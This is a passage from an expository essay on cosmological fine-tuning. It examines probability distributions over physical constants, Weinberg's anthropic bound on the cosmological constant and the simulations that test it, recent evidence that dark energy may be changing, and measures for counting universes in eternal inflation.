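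The assumption of equal probability is a problem even if the limit is right. If the top quark's mass, about 173 GeV, could equally well have been anything up to the Planck scale, the probability of a value that low would be less than two in 10<sup>17</sup>. Yet Adams says that the top quark's mass has little effect on anything now happening in the universe. An even distribution makes all the known particle masses look extraordinarily small, including those that life does not depend on. A tiny probability for the masses that do matter to life would therefore be partly a result of assuming that distribution.

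The strength of the strong force is a pure number, with no units, so the Planck scale does not limit it. For such constants, Barnes replies that nobody has to use an even distribution. For example, suppose that the probability of a strength below *x* is

*x*/(*x* + *m*)

where *m* is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. This distribution has no upper limit, and its probabilities add up to one. If *m* equals the actual strength, the narrow range has a probability of 12 per cent and Adams's range has 79 per cent. If *m* is 1,000 times larger, the figures are 0.06 and 9 per cent. Barnes is right that the mathematical problem disappears. The physicist still has to choose *m*, and that choice changes the probability of the narrow range by a factor of 200.

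Adams notes that the masses of the six known quarks are fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which might suggest a logarithmic distribution. Six values provide more evidence than one, but the inference assumes that masses vary among the quarks in one universe in the same way that a single quark's mass would vary between universes. Pruss doubts arguments of this type because he sees no reason to think that the constants have a common origin or belong to a natural kind, as samples of one metal do.

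Colyvan and colleagues admit that their objection would weaken if physics supplied both the range and the distribution. Even then, they say, a low probability for life would give us a reason to doubt the distribution and prefer one concentrated on the life-permitting values. Barnes rightly replies that assuming the constant lies in the right range makes the data certain but lowers the theory's prior by the same factor, so the new version ends up no more plausible than the old one. The concentrated distribution gains an advantage only if we have an independent reason for it.

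The philosopher Robin Collins instead limits the range to values for which we can tell whether life would be possible. John Leslie, another philosopher, defended a similar idea with the example of a bullet that hits a lone fly in a large empty area. The hit suggests a marksman, even if some distant area is so thick with flies that any bullet landing there would hit one. Colyvan and colleagues ask how large the local area is supposed to be, since its size determines the probability.

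Collins answers this by letting our knowledge set the boundary, but the boundary then moves whenever physicists improve their calculations. If they learned to assess a range ten times as wide and found only lifeless universes in the new part, an even distribution would make life ten times less probable. A credence may reasonably change with what we know, but this one would change because someone had chosen to exclude the values we could not assess.

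### Accepting that coarse tuning is improbable

Pruss accepts the conclusion that the critics consider absurd, and thinks that coarse tuning is good evidence too. He imagines that a large bomb is about to explode somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place more likely than any other. People on Earth would have no reason to worry, because the danger would be tiny in a very large finite universe and adding more space could only reduce it. Similarly, if *K* had to be below 1,000, we would give the life-permitting range a probability of 1.22 per cent, and removing the limit should lower that probability. The same reasoning works for any finite range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey Koperski also argues that counting coarse tuning as evidence is less unacceptable than it first appears.

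To make the view consistent, Pruss gives up countable additivity and adds probabilities only for finite lists. He points out that nobody can add probabilities this way for every infinite collection anyway. Each exact reading on the dial has probability zero, but together the readings have probability one. He sees no reason why rational belief should obey additivity for infinite collections that can be listed but not for larger ones. He keeps additivity for finite lists because anyone who violates it can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

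The result is a uniform distribution over all positive numbers in which every finite interval has probability zero. Unbounded sets can have positive probability. For instance, the set containing the first tenth of each interval between consecutive whole numbers has probability 0.1.

Pruss also considers giving each interval of length one an infinitesimal probability *i*, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. This would preserve the difference between fine and coarse tuning, but he credits Timothy McGrew with showing that it conflicts with countable additivity. Adding the probabilities one at a time gives *i* + *i* + *i* + …, while adding them in pairs gives 2*i* + 2*i* + 2*i* + …. Both sums should equal one, but the second is twice the first.

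Giving up countable additivity causes a problem that appears in one of Pruss's own arguments. He describes a bet that the bomb won't explode near the Earth. Before betting, you learn whether the explosion will be within 10<sup>100</sup> miles. You should accept the bet whichever answer you get, so he concludes that you should accept it without hearing the answer. This inference is sound when there are only two possible answers.

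Suppose that two unrelated constants both follow Pruss's distribution. Anyone who learns the value of either one, whatever it is, should be certain that the other is larger, because all the smaller values together have probability zero. If they could reason as in the bomb example, they should be certain before learning either value that each constant is larger than the other, which is impossible. Pruss therefore has to reject that form of reasoning when there are infinitely many possible answers, although it seems just as natural in that case.

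His view also makes the nuclear physics irrelevant. The narrow range for the strong force and Adams's range, whose upper end is 400 times its lower end, would both have probability zero. Physicists would not need to study deuterons or stars, since knowing that the range was finite would be enough. His view is consistent, but fine-tuning for life seemed remarkable because the range is narrow, and on his view the narrowness makes no difference.

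### Whether a share of parameter space needs a measure

Helbig tries to avoid these difficulties by separating fine-tuning for life from probability. He says the universe is fine-tuned for life because most of parameter space, the set of all combinations of values for the constants, is hostile to life. On his account, this would be true even if no other values were possible or if some distant part of parameter space permitted life. Adams finds one candidate for such a part, in which electrons are at least 81 times as heavy as protons instead of 1,836 times lighter. Helbig would reply that most of the space is still hostile.

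Saying "most" requires comparing the sizes of ranges, and a constant has no single natural scale for measuring them. Pruss shows this by replacing *K* with *C* = *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>. A physicist can rewrite every equation in terms of *C* without changing any prediction. As *K* rises from zero to infinity, *C* falls from 1 toward 0, so its range is finite. The table adds two more variables that would work equally well.

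| Variable | Full range | Values that allow life | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* | 0 to infinity | 8.0 to 20.2 | 0 |
| *e*<sup>−*K*</sup> | 0 to 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> to 0.00034 | 0.03% |
| *e*<sup>−*K*/12</sup> | 0 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 33% |
| *K*<sup>10</sup>/(*K*<sup>10</sup> + 12.7<sup>10</sup>) | 0 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 98% |

The same universes permit life in every row. Pruss says he does not know how to solve this problem, but he hopes that the simplicity of a law might favour one variable over another. Simplicity would rule out the variable in the last row, which was designed to give a large share, but it does not settle the choice between variables that physicists use, such as the strong force's coupling *g* and *α*<sub>s</sub> = *g*²/4π. If *α*<sub>s</sub> can be up to 1,000 times its actual value, the narrow range covers 0.06 per cent of the possible values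 of *α*<sub>s</sub> but 0.8 per cent of those of *g*.

Helbig is right that a share of parameter space need not be a probability. But a share needs a measure, so "most of parameter space is hostile" can be true with one measure and false with another. Helbig accepts this for the flatness of space, and it applies just as much to the constants.

The sensitivity of life to the constants does not have this problem. If *α*<sub>s</sub> falls by 6 per cent, or equivalently if *g* falls by about 3 per cent, the deuteron is no longer bound. When Helbig uses "fine-tuned" to mean only this sensitivity, he needs neither a distribution nor a measure of the whole space.

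According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cory Juhl doubts that life's sensitivity to the constants should surprise anyone. Life depends on many varied, independent facts, and he expects anything like that to be sensitive to the constants. Colyvan and colleagues cite the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*, which requires constants in a range at least as narrow as the one that permits life. Both depend on the same nuclear physics of deuterons and carbon, so that physics cannot explain why the range for life should seem more significant.

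## The cosmological constant

For the strong force, physicists had to guess both the range of possible strengths and the distribution over it. They have a better argument in the case of the cosmological constant, which describes the energy density of empty space. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg gave a reason to expect an even distribution over the narrow range of values that allows galaxies, and concluded that the constant should be small but probably not zero. Astronomers found such a constant eleven years later.

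### The energy of empty space

Einstein added the cosmological constant, Λ, to the equations of general relativity in 1917. Because its energy density stays the same as space expands, a positive constant eventually makes the expansion speed up, while a large negative one makes the universe collapse. Cosmologists call whatever is speeding up the expansion "dark energy", whether or not its density is constant.

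In early 1998, two teams announced that exploding stars seemed to be racing away from the Earth, driven by an unknown repulsive force (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). The energy density that would explain this is equivalent to about 6 × 10<sup>−27</sup> kilograms, or between three and four protons, per cubic metre, which is a little over twice the average density of matter today.

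Quantum theory seems to predict a far higher density than we observe. In a quantum field, every possible wave has some minimum energy, even when the field contains no particles. The total density of this energy, for all waves below a cut-off energy *E*, is proportional to *E*⁴. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, note that a cut-off of about a thousandth of an electronvolt would give the observed density. Physicists trust their theories up to much higher energies, and each tenfold increase in the cut-off raises the predicted density by a factor of ten thousand.

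| Cut-off energy | In electronvolts | Predicted density divided by observed density |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the top quark | 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> | About 10<sup>57</sup> |
| A possible scale for new physics | 10<sup>13</sup> | About 10<sup>64</sup> |
| Planck scale | 10<sup>28</sup> | About 10<sup>124</sup> |

The often-quoted gap of about 120 orders of magnitude between the predicted and observed vacuum energy density comes from cutting off the calculation at the Planck scale. Sorini and colleagues call this method deeply flawed because it conflicts with relativity and gives empty space the wrong pressure. A better calculation gives a density of about *M*⁴ for a particle of mass *M*. The top quark alone then contributes about 10<sup>57</sup> times the observed density, so a large gap remains even without the Planck-scale cut-off.

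Astronomers measure the sum of Einstein's constant and all the quantum contributions, so these terms would have to cancel to between 57 and about 120 digits. This is the cosmological constant problem. As with the Higgs mass, this shows that the total is sensitive to small changes in the terms, but calling the cancellation improbable requires a probability distribution over universes.

### The view that there is no puzzle

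Bianchi and Rovelli (2010), in *Why all these prejudices against a constant?*, deny that the observed value of the cosmological constant, Λ, is mysterious. *Positive Cosmological Constant and Quantum Theory* (2010) summarises their argument, which starts from the fact that the most general form of Einstein's equations contains both Newton's constant and Λ. They argue that nobody asks why Newton's constant is not zero, and that there is no better reason to expect the special case in which Λ is zero. *Considerations on Quantum Gravity Phenomenology* (2021) likewise treats Λ as a constant of nature that physicists had not measured until recently. It adds that a whole research community had expected a negative value on theoretical grounds and was wrong.

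Bianchi and Rovelli also cite the physicist Robert Jaffe on the Casimir effect, a small attraction between two uncharged metal plates. Physicists often present this effect as evidence that the energy of empty space is real. Jaffe points out that the force would vanish if electromagnetism had no strength, so it depends on the charges inside the plates and not on empty space alone.

This is a good answer to anyone who thought the constant should be zero, but it does less to remove the problem of the cancellation. Jaffe's point weakens one piece of evidence for the quantum contributions without showing that they are absent. If they exist, Einstein's constant is only one part of the value astronomers measured. Someone who accepts Bianchi and Rovelli's view needs no distribution over universes, but still has to explain why the other part has no visible effect.

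### Weinberg's limit

Galaxies formed because some regions of the early universe were slightly denser than average, and gravity pulled more matter into them. A large cosmological constant would have stopped this process by driving matter apart too soon. We can estimate the limit as follows:

1. Suppose that a region is denser than average by a small fraction δ when the average density of matter is *ρ*<sub>m</sub>.
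2. While matter dominates, this fraction grows in proportion to the size of the universe. The region collapses when the fraction reaches about one, after the universe has expanded by a factor of about 1/δ.
3. By then the average density of matter has fallen to about *ρ*<sub>m</sub>δ³.
4. If the energy density of empty space, *ρ*<sub>V</sub>, is larger than this, the expansion is already speeding up and the region never collapses.

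The region can therefore form a galaxy only if *ρ*<sub>V</sub> is below about *ρ*<sub>m</sub>δ³. *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, by Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, uses a full calculation for a sphere, which multiplies this limit by 500/729, or about 0.69.

Weinberg assumed that the earliest galaxies formed when distances in the universe were about a fifth of what they are now. The density of matter was then 5³, or 125, times its present value, so a vacuum energy much more than 100 times the present density of matter would have prevented those galaxies from forming. This bound was only a few orders of magnitude above the upper limit astronomers had already set from observations, and he saw no reason for the true value to be far below it. According to *Categorizing Different Approaches to the Cosmological Constant Problem*, he therefore expected astronomers to discover a non-zero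 constant soon. Most physicists at the time believed it was exactly zero.

### From a limit to a probability

Suppose that the constant varies among many universes, or among distant parts of one universe. Martel and colleagues write the probability that an observer finds a given vacuum energy as

*P*<sub>obs</sub>(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) = *A*(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) *P*(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) / ∫ *A*(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) *P*(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) d*ρ*<sub>V</sub>

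Here *P* is the prior, which describes how common each value is whether or not anyone observes it, and *A* is the average number of astronomers in a universe with that value. The formula assumes that we are typical of these astronomers.

Weinberg took the prior to be flat, which means that equal ranges of *ρ*<sub>V</sub> are equally probable. A smooth distribution that extends up to the Planck scale would change by only about one part in 10<sup>118</sup> over the range that allows galaxies, so we can treat it as constant there. The constant then cancels from the top and bottom of the formula. If the number of astronomers is also proportional to the fraction *F* of matter that ends up in galaxies, the result is

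*P*<sub>obs</sub>(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) = *F*(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) / ∫ *F*(*ρ*<sub>V</sub>) d*ρ*<sub>V</sub>

This avoids the normalisability objection to fine-tuning arguments, because it doesn't require knowing how far the full range extends or what the prior is outside the part that allows galaxies.

A logarithmic prior would not be flat in this sense, because it becomes infinitely large as *ρ*<sub>V</sub> approaches zero. Martel and colleagues reject it because no known physics makes zero a special value. They draw an analogy with the temperatures of Antarctic ice. The distribution of those temperatures must end at absolute zero and at the melting point, but there is no reason to expect anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

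If *ρ*<sub>V</sub> is what remains when large, unrelated contributions cancel, small remainders should be spread evenly on both sides of zero. This is a stronger reason for a flat prior than ignorance alone. But the argument fails if some unknown law favours zero. Stephen Hawking and Sidney Coleman argued that quantum gravity produces a sharp peak there. Other physicists challenged this conclusion, and Martel and colleagues assume there is no such peak.

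People disagree about whether the argument requires the universes to exist. Martel and colleagues say that without them there is "no justification" for the argument, and that with them it is only common sense. Sorini and colleagues reply that the calculation is the same for merely possible universes, and *Do anthropic arguments really work?* (2022) also accepts a hypothetical ensemble. But the factor *A* is easier to justify if the universes are real, because a universe with more astronomers then contributes more measurements. If there is only one universe, our existence rules out values that allow no people, but it doesn't favour values that allow more people unless we add something like the self-indication assumption.

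### The 1998 calculation

Martel and colleagues calculated *F* by treating each dense region as a sphere surrounded by an equal volume of thinner matter, some of which later falls in. They assumed the density variations follow a bell curve of width *σ*, and estimated *σ* from the COBE satellite's measurements of the microwave background. They also smoothed away the smallest variations, since small clumps of matter may not hold on to the heavy elements needed for planets.

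The resulting distribution depends on a single quantity, *σ*³*ρ*<sub>m</sub>. Ninety per cent of astronomers would find a vacuum energy between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average that astronomers find. Much larger values are rare because they prevent galaxies from forming, and values extremely close to zero are rare because they make up only a tiny part of the range that allows galaxies.

The median of this distribution is a vacuum energy about five or six times the density of matter. The observed ratio is 2.3. The median is calculated using roughly the measured rate of expansion and assuming that observers need a galaxy about as large as the Milky Way. If a star cluster with a millionth of that mass were enough, the median ratio would be about 12. According to *Inflation, Quantum Cosmology and the Anthropic Principle*, the published version of the calculation gives a probability of 5 to 12 per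 cent for a value as small as ours, depending on the assumptions. *On likely values of the cosmological constant* gives about 5 to 10 per cent.

This was a success for a distribution over universes. With the same flat prior but no selection effect, the probability of a value as small as ours would be about 10<sup>−120</sup>. With the selection effect, it is 5 to 12 per cent, so the observed value is lower than most astronomers in the ensemble would find, but not very surprising. Martel and colleagues said they would conclude that the argument does not explain the vacuum energy in our universe if it turned out to be more than 100 times smaller than the average.

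The calculation still assumes the ensemble. *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* calls the explanation incomplete without both a particle theory that lets Λ vary and a theory of the early universe from which the prior can be derived.

### Letting the early density variations change

Martel and colleagues varied the cosmological constant but held every other property of the universe fixed, including *σ*, the size of the early variations in density. If *σ* had been ten times larger, galaxies would have formed much sooner, when matter was about 1,000 times denser. They could then have formed even with a cosmological constant 1,000 times larger.

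This matters if *σ* also differs between universes. Making *σ* ten times larger makes the range of cosmological constants that allows galaxies 1,000 times wider, so with a flat prior there are 1,000 times as many observers. Most observers would therefore see larger density variations and a larger cosmological constant than we do, unless larger variations are rare enough to compensate or are harmful to life. Sorini and colleagues expect similar effects if the amount of matter or the strength of gravity can vary.

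Weinberg's argument about zero does not help with *σ*, because the range of *σ* that matters is not a tiny part of a much larger one. We need a prior for *σ* over many orders of magnitude, as we do for the strength of the strong force. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a conditional probability. It shows how likely different values of the constant are if everything else is as we observe it. The 5 to 12 per cent is still valid in that sense, but it explains less than it seems to because it leaves open why *σ* is so small.

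### Counting possible observations

*Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* (Starkman and Trotta, 2006) keeps the flat prior and the other properties of the universe, but replaces the number of observers with the largest number of observations one observer could ever make.

Every observation uses some energy, and the minimum depends on the temperature of the surroundings. In the far future, this is the temperature of the event horizon, which is proportional to √Λ. An observer who wants to make as many observations as possible should therefore collect energy and save it until the universe has cooled to that temperature. The maximum number of observations is

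*N* = energy collected / (*k* × final temperature)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If a small Λ becomes 100 times smaller, an observer can collect matter from a region about ten times as large, and each observation costs a tenth as much energy. The number of possible observations therefore grows by a factor of 100, in proportion to 1/Λ.

With a flat prior, this weighting gives every factor of ten in Λ about the same probability, so the calculation needs a smallest possible value. Starkman and Trotta use about 10<sup>−377</sup> times the observed value, based on estimates that string theory, a proposed theory of all particles and forces, allows about 10<sup>500</sup> kinds of empty space. The probability of observing a constant at least as large as ours is then about one in 100,000, or about one in 2,000 if intelligent observers typically appear when the universe is a tenth of its present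 age.

The exact probability depends heavily on the smallest value allowed for the constant. By the same formulas, a minimum of one thousandth of our universe's value would give a probability of roughly half a per cent. The calculation also counts possible observations, nearly all of which require an observer who stores energy for an immense time, and nobody knows whether real observers do this. Starkman and Trotta claim only that their weighting is no worse than the usual one. Their example shows that a flat prior produces a prediction only after someone decides what to count, much as the verdict on Boltzmann brains depended on the reference class.

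### Counting entropy

In *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, Bousso, Harnik and colleagues (2007) tried to avoid assumptions about what observers are like. All observers need usable energy, and using energy produces entropy, so the team weighted each universe by the entropy its matter produces. In our universe, most of that entropy comes from dust heated by starlight.

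They count only the entropy produced inside a causal diamond, which is the region of spacetime that can receive a signal from the start of an observer's path through the universe and send one back to the path before it ends. A larger Λ makes the expansion speed up sooner, so the diamond contains less matter and fewer stars.

*Curvature Constraints from the Causal Entropic Principle* (2009) reports that the first applications of this method predicted the observed value of the cosmological constant. The method has an advantage over counting observers because it does not need to specify what kind of galaxy or planet life requires. But it does require choosing a region, and *Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Lambda* (2009) reports that changing the region or the weighting can easily make a likely value exponentially unlikely.

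### Simulating other universes

Early calculations estimated how much matter would collapse into galaxies, but not how many stars those galaxies would form. Sudoh, Totani and colleagues (2016), in *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant*, used a more detailed model of galaxies that reproduces many observations. Earlier work had reached a reasonable probability only by assuming that observers need a galaxy about as massive as ours, although smaller galaxies also contain stars. Sudoh and colleagues dropped this assumption and found a probability of 6.7 per cent for a cosmological constant as small as the one we observe.

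In *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (2018), Barnes, Elahi and colleagues simulated seven universes with a program called EAGLE, which follows gas and dark matter as they form galaxies and includes how black holes and exploding stars heat the gas. All seven had the same early conditions, but the cosmological constant ranged from zero to 300 times its value in our universe.

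In the simulations, a constant ten times larger than ours made little difference to star formation. In our universe, star formation peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and the expansion did not begin to speed up until about 7.6 billion years. With a constant 100 times ours, only 0.5 per cent of ordinary matter had become stars after 20 billion years, compared with about 4 per cent when the constant was zero. This was partly because exploding stars and black holes blew gas out of the galaxies and the expansion carried it away. In our universe, much of this gas falls back and forms new stars.

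Barnes and colleagues then compared three ways of weighting the universes, all with a flat prior. When they gave equal weight to equal amounts of matter, half of all observers found a constant more than 59 times ours, and only about 2 per cent found one as small as ours. When they counted observers inside a causal diamond or a similar region called a causal patch, between 73 and 93 per cent found a constant no larger than ours.

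To see why the results differed so much, they repeated the calculation with the same star formation rate in every universe. The typical values for the diamond and the patch hardly changed, so the prediction came almost entirely from the size of the region, not from the effect of Λ on galaxies. They therefore deny that agreement with observation is a reason to prefer these regions. One could invent a weighting that made any value practically certain, so a theory of many universes has to justify its own weighting.

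Sorini and colleagues replaced the simulations with equations for star formation, which let them study constants up to 100,000 times ours and follow each universe indefinitely. They found that stars form most efficiently when the constant is about a tenth of ours. In that case 27 per cent of ordinary matter eventually becomes stars, compared with 23 per cent in our universe. The share falls below 5 per cent only when the constant is more than 100 times ours.

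This counts against Weinberg's explanation. A flat prior makes large values much more common than small ones, so the typical observer finds a large constant even though stars form less efficiently in universes where it is large. Half of all observers would find a constant more than 539 times ours, and only 0.5 per cent would find one as small as ours. The average is therefore well over 100 times our value, and Martel and colleagues said they would give up the explanation if it reached 100 times.

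| Calculation | Prior and weighting | Probability of a value no larger than ours |
|---|---|---|
| Martel and colleagues | Flat prior, matter in galaxies | 5 to 12% |
| Sudoh and colleagues | Flat prior, mass of stars | 6.7% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Flat prior, observers per unit of matter | 1.9 to 2.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Flat prior, observers in a causal diamond | 73 to 90% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Flat prior, mass of stars | 0.5% |
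| Sorini and colleagues | Prior even in the energy scale of empty space, mass of stars | 39% |
| Starkman and Trotta | Flat prior, possible observations | More than 99.99% |

The calculations closest to Weinberg's argument use a flat prior and count stars, galaxies or observers per unit of matter. Their results range from 0.5 to 12 per cent, partly because some of the astrophysics is unsettled. For example, Sorini and colleagues do not explicitly include heating by black holes. Adding it could reduce late star formation in universes with large constants and raise their figure. All these calculations leave out negative constants, although a flat prior makes small negative values as common as small positive ones.

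The 39 per cent comes from a different prior. The energy density of empty space is proportional to the fourth power of an energy scale, and Sorini and colleagues spread probability evenly over that scale instead of over the density. This makes small densities likely enough that our value is not unusual. They know of no compelling reason to choose this prior, and it works only if the density cannot be negative. If the density is what remains after positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, Weinberg's flat prior is easier to defend.

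Sorini and colleagues also examined why we live at a time when the densities of matter and empty space are similar. The Sun formed close to the time when the two were equal. If the constant were 100 times ours, half of all stars would form within about 20 billion years, but by then empty space would be about 10<sup>14</sup> times as dense as matter. Observers in general should therefore not expect the coincidence we see. A selection effect might explain the coincidence only if it also explained why our constant is so small.

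### Whether dark energy is constant

All these calculations assume that the energy density of empty space does not change. Recent observations have cast some doubt on this. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies, whose spacing contains a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe. Cosmologists know the length of this pattern and use it to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times.

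Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio *w* of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, *w* is always −1. As space expands, the density falls if *w* is above −1 and rises if *w* is below −1. According to *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026), DESI's 2025 results and the microwave background together favour a changing *w* by about 3.1 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, random error would produce a discrepancy this large about once in 500 times.

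The strength of the evidence depends on which supernovae cosmologists add to the data. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reports that one set raised the preference for changing dark energy to 4.2 standard deviations, but a recalibration reduced it to 3.2. A Bayesian comparison using the recalibrated data favours changing dark energy only weakly. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried five formulas for *w* with three sets of supernovae and found preferences between 2.1 and 3.7 standard deviations. The fits suggest that the density of dark energy once rose and is now falling.

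In September 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported that a new catalogue of supernovae also pointed to a change in dark energy. In November, Quanta Magazine reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, did not quite fit the standard theory. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said she was very convinced that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The expansion is still speeding up, as *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported in June.

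A changing density is therefore a serious possibility but not established. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* adds that measurements of the expansion alone cannot identify the cause, which could be a new form of energy or a change in the law of gravity.

If dark energy really is changing, a constant cannot fully explain the accelerating expansion, and Bianchi and Rovelli's account would be incomplete. The cosmological constant problem would remain, because the quantum contributions would still have to cancel. Sorini and colleagues note that theories of changing dark energy usually move the tuning to another parameter, such as the mass scale of a new field.

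Weinberg's upper limit would still apply in a modified form, since any energy that speeds up the expansion too early prevents galaxies from forming. The probabilities would be harder to calculate, because physicists would need a distribution over the properties of the new field and its starting value instead of a flat prior over one number. If dark energy fades away, the universe may never settle into the permanent, slightly warm emptiness that produces Boltzmann brains, and Schilling mentions a remote possibility that it will eventually collapse.

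## Eternal inflation and infinitely many universes

In his argument, Weinberg assumes that the cosmological constant varies among many universes. Many cosmologists think that inflation and string theory together would produce such universes. A distribution over them would describe something real, so nobody would have to defend it as a state of belief. But there would be infinitely many of these universes, and an infinite collection does not by itself determine what share of its members have a given property.

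### How inflation could go on forever

In the simplest models, the energy of a false vacuum drives inflation. A false vacuum is a state that lasts for a while and then decays at random, like a radioactive atom. Where it decays, inflation stops and a hot, expanding region forms. Guth calls this region a pocket universe in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. Because the false vacuum expands faster than it decays, it does not eventually disappear as a radioactive sample does.

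Guth illustrates this with a strip of false vacuum that triples in length at each step while a third of it decays. After one step there is one pocket universe and two inflating stretches, each as long as the original strip. After ten steps there are 1,023 pocket universes and 1,024 inflating stretches. Inflation ends in more and more places but never everywhere, so the number of pocket universes grows without limit.

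In other models, a field rolls down an energy slope while random quantum jumps push it up or down. In the time space takes to grow by a factor of *e* in every direction, one region becomes *e*³, or about 20, regions of the original size. If each has more than a one-in-20 chance of ending up higher on the slope, the inflating regions multiply forever. Guth thinks that almost all models of inflation are eternal into the future. Under plausible assumptions, though, the inflating region must have a past boundary, which some other physics has to explain.

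In string theory, the pocket universes could have different constants. The theory's extra dimensions, which are too small to see, can settle into an estimated 10<sup>500</sup> to 10<sup>1000</sup> long-lived states, or vacua. The same basic laws hold in all of them, but particle masses, forces and the cosmological constant can differ. Physicists call this collection of vacua the string landscape. Eternal inflation could produce infinitely many pocket universes in each vacuum.

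Both parts of this picture are speculative. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues argue in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) that eternal inflation needs only one sufficiently long-lived vacuum with positive energy, and that ours seems to be one if dark energy is constant. Recent signs that dark energy may be changing weaken the claim about our vacuum.

### Infinity divided by infinity

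Hincks compares our universe to a royal flush in poker. If someone deals hands forever, royal flushes will turn up, and a player can calculate how rare they are. Nobody knows how to calculate how rare pocket universes with our constants are. Infinitely many have our constants and infinitely many don't, so the fraction that do is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

Schiffrin and Wald's example of the even numbers shows the same problem. Each list below contains every whole number exactly once, but the fraction that is even depends on the order.

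| Order of the list | Even numbers in the first 3,000 entries | Share approached |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, … | 1,500 | One half |
| 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, … | 1,000 | One third |
| Nine odd numbers, then one even, and so on | 300 | One tenth |

Most people would choose the first list because numbers have a usual order. Pocket universes have no such order, and listing them by when they formed would not settle it. Guth points out that no signal could travel from the start of one to the start of another, so according to relativity, some observers would say that the first formed earlier and others that the second did.

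We cannot measure the missing shares by observation either. *The Multiverse*, in its chapter *All the Worlds from the Primordial Bubbles*, notes that we presumably cannot collect any data from other pocket universes. So even if the ensemble is real, we still have the original difficulty of observing only one universe, and the ensemble's infinite size adds a second difficulty.

### Proper time and the youngness paradox

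A multiverse measure is a rule for comparing numbers of observers or events across infinitely many universes. Many of the proposed measures use a volume cut-off, which makes the multiverse finite so that its contents can be counted. For two kinds of event, *A* and *B*, the relative probability is

*P<sub>A</sub>*/*P<sub>B</sub>* = lim *N<sub>A</sub>*/*N<sub>B</sub>*

Here *N<sub>A</sub>* and *N<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers of events before the cut-off, and the limit is taken as the cut-off moves later. With the usual choices of time coordinate, the ratio converges to a value that does not depend on how inflation began. This is attractive because a physicist would not need a distribution over initial states, but the value does depend on how the cut-off is defined.

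The simplest cut-off uses proper time, measured by hypothetical clocks spread through a finite region of inflating space. The clocks all start at zero and then move freely. We count everything that happens before they reach a chosen time, and then let that time increase without limit.

Guth tests this kind of rule with a toy model in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*. The number of new pocket universes doubles at every step, and observers appear at a constant rate throughout each one's life. Suppose a pocket universe lasts ten steps. The table compares a fixed time limit with a rule that includes the whole life of every pocket universe formed before the limit.

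| Age of the pocket universe | Observers before a fixed time | Observers over whole lives |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 50% | 10% |
| Second step | 25% | 10% |
| Tenth step | 0.1% | 10% |

The fixed limit favours young universes because most pocket universes have only just formed at that time. The effect would be far stronger in real inflation. Guth estimates that the false vacuum grows by a factor of *e* in about 10<sup>−37</sup> seconds, so the number of pocket universes increases by a factor of *e*<sup>10<sup>37</sup></sup> every second.

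Guth calls the result the youngness paradox. Suppose a civilisation needs some minimum time to become as advanced as ours. A pocket universe must then be at least a second older to contain a civilisation that is a second ahead of us. The rule makes such universes rarer by a factor of *e*<sup>10<sup>37</sup></sup>, so it would be practically certain that nobody in the visible universe is ahead of us. Guth says this might explain why we haven't heard from aliens, but he finds it more plausible that the rule is wrong.

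Observations also count against the rule. In *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Freivogel (2011) reports that the rule makes living 13 billion years after the Big Bang *e*<sup>10<sup>60</sup></sup> times more probable than living at 13.7 billion years, the best estimate of our universe's age at the time. Under the rule, most observers would be brains that fluctuated into existence in the hot early universe. Freivogel knows of no simple, well-defined change that would fix the rule.

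### Scale factor time

The scale factor cut-off uses the same drifting clocks, but each clock advances by one unit whenever the space around it grows by a factor of *e*, however long that takes. Fast-inflating regions therefore reach the cut-off sooner in ordinary time and no longer dominate the count.

The volume of space grows by a factor of about *e*³, or 20, per unit, so the rule still favours early observers. But at today's rate of expansion, one unit takes about 14 billion years, so the 0.7 billion years that produced the factor of *e*<sup>10<sup>60</sup></sup> are a twentieth of a unit. This reduces the preference for the earlier date to a factor of about 1.2.

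*Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) finds that this measure gives a distribution for the constant that agrees well with the observed value. If the constant is large, space expands by many factors of *e* before observers appear. Because the measure tracks time by expansion, those observers come late and get little weight.

The rule is problematic wherever space is not expanding. Gravity can make the paths of neighbouring clocks cross, after which a single place has several times. Inside a galaxy, the time then depends on how matter moved there. Freivogel says this does not conflict with observation but "just seems wrong".

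### The causal patch

The causal patch cut-off follows one path through spacetime to its end and counts only events that could send a signal to some point on the path. It does not use a time limit. The causal diamond, which Bousso and Harnik used to predict the cosmological constant, is part of the region containing these events.

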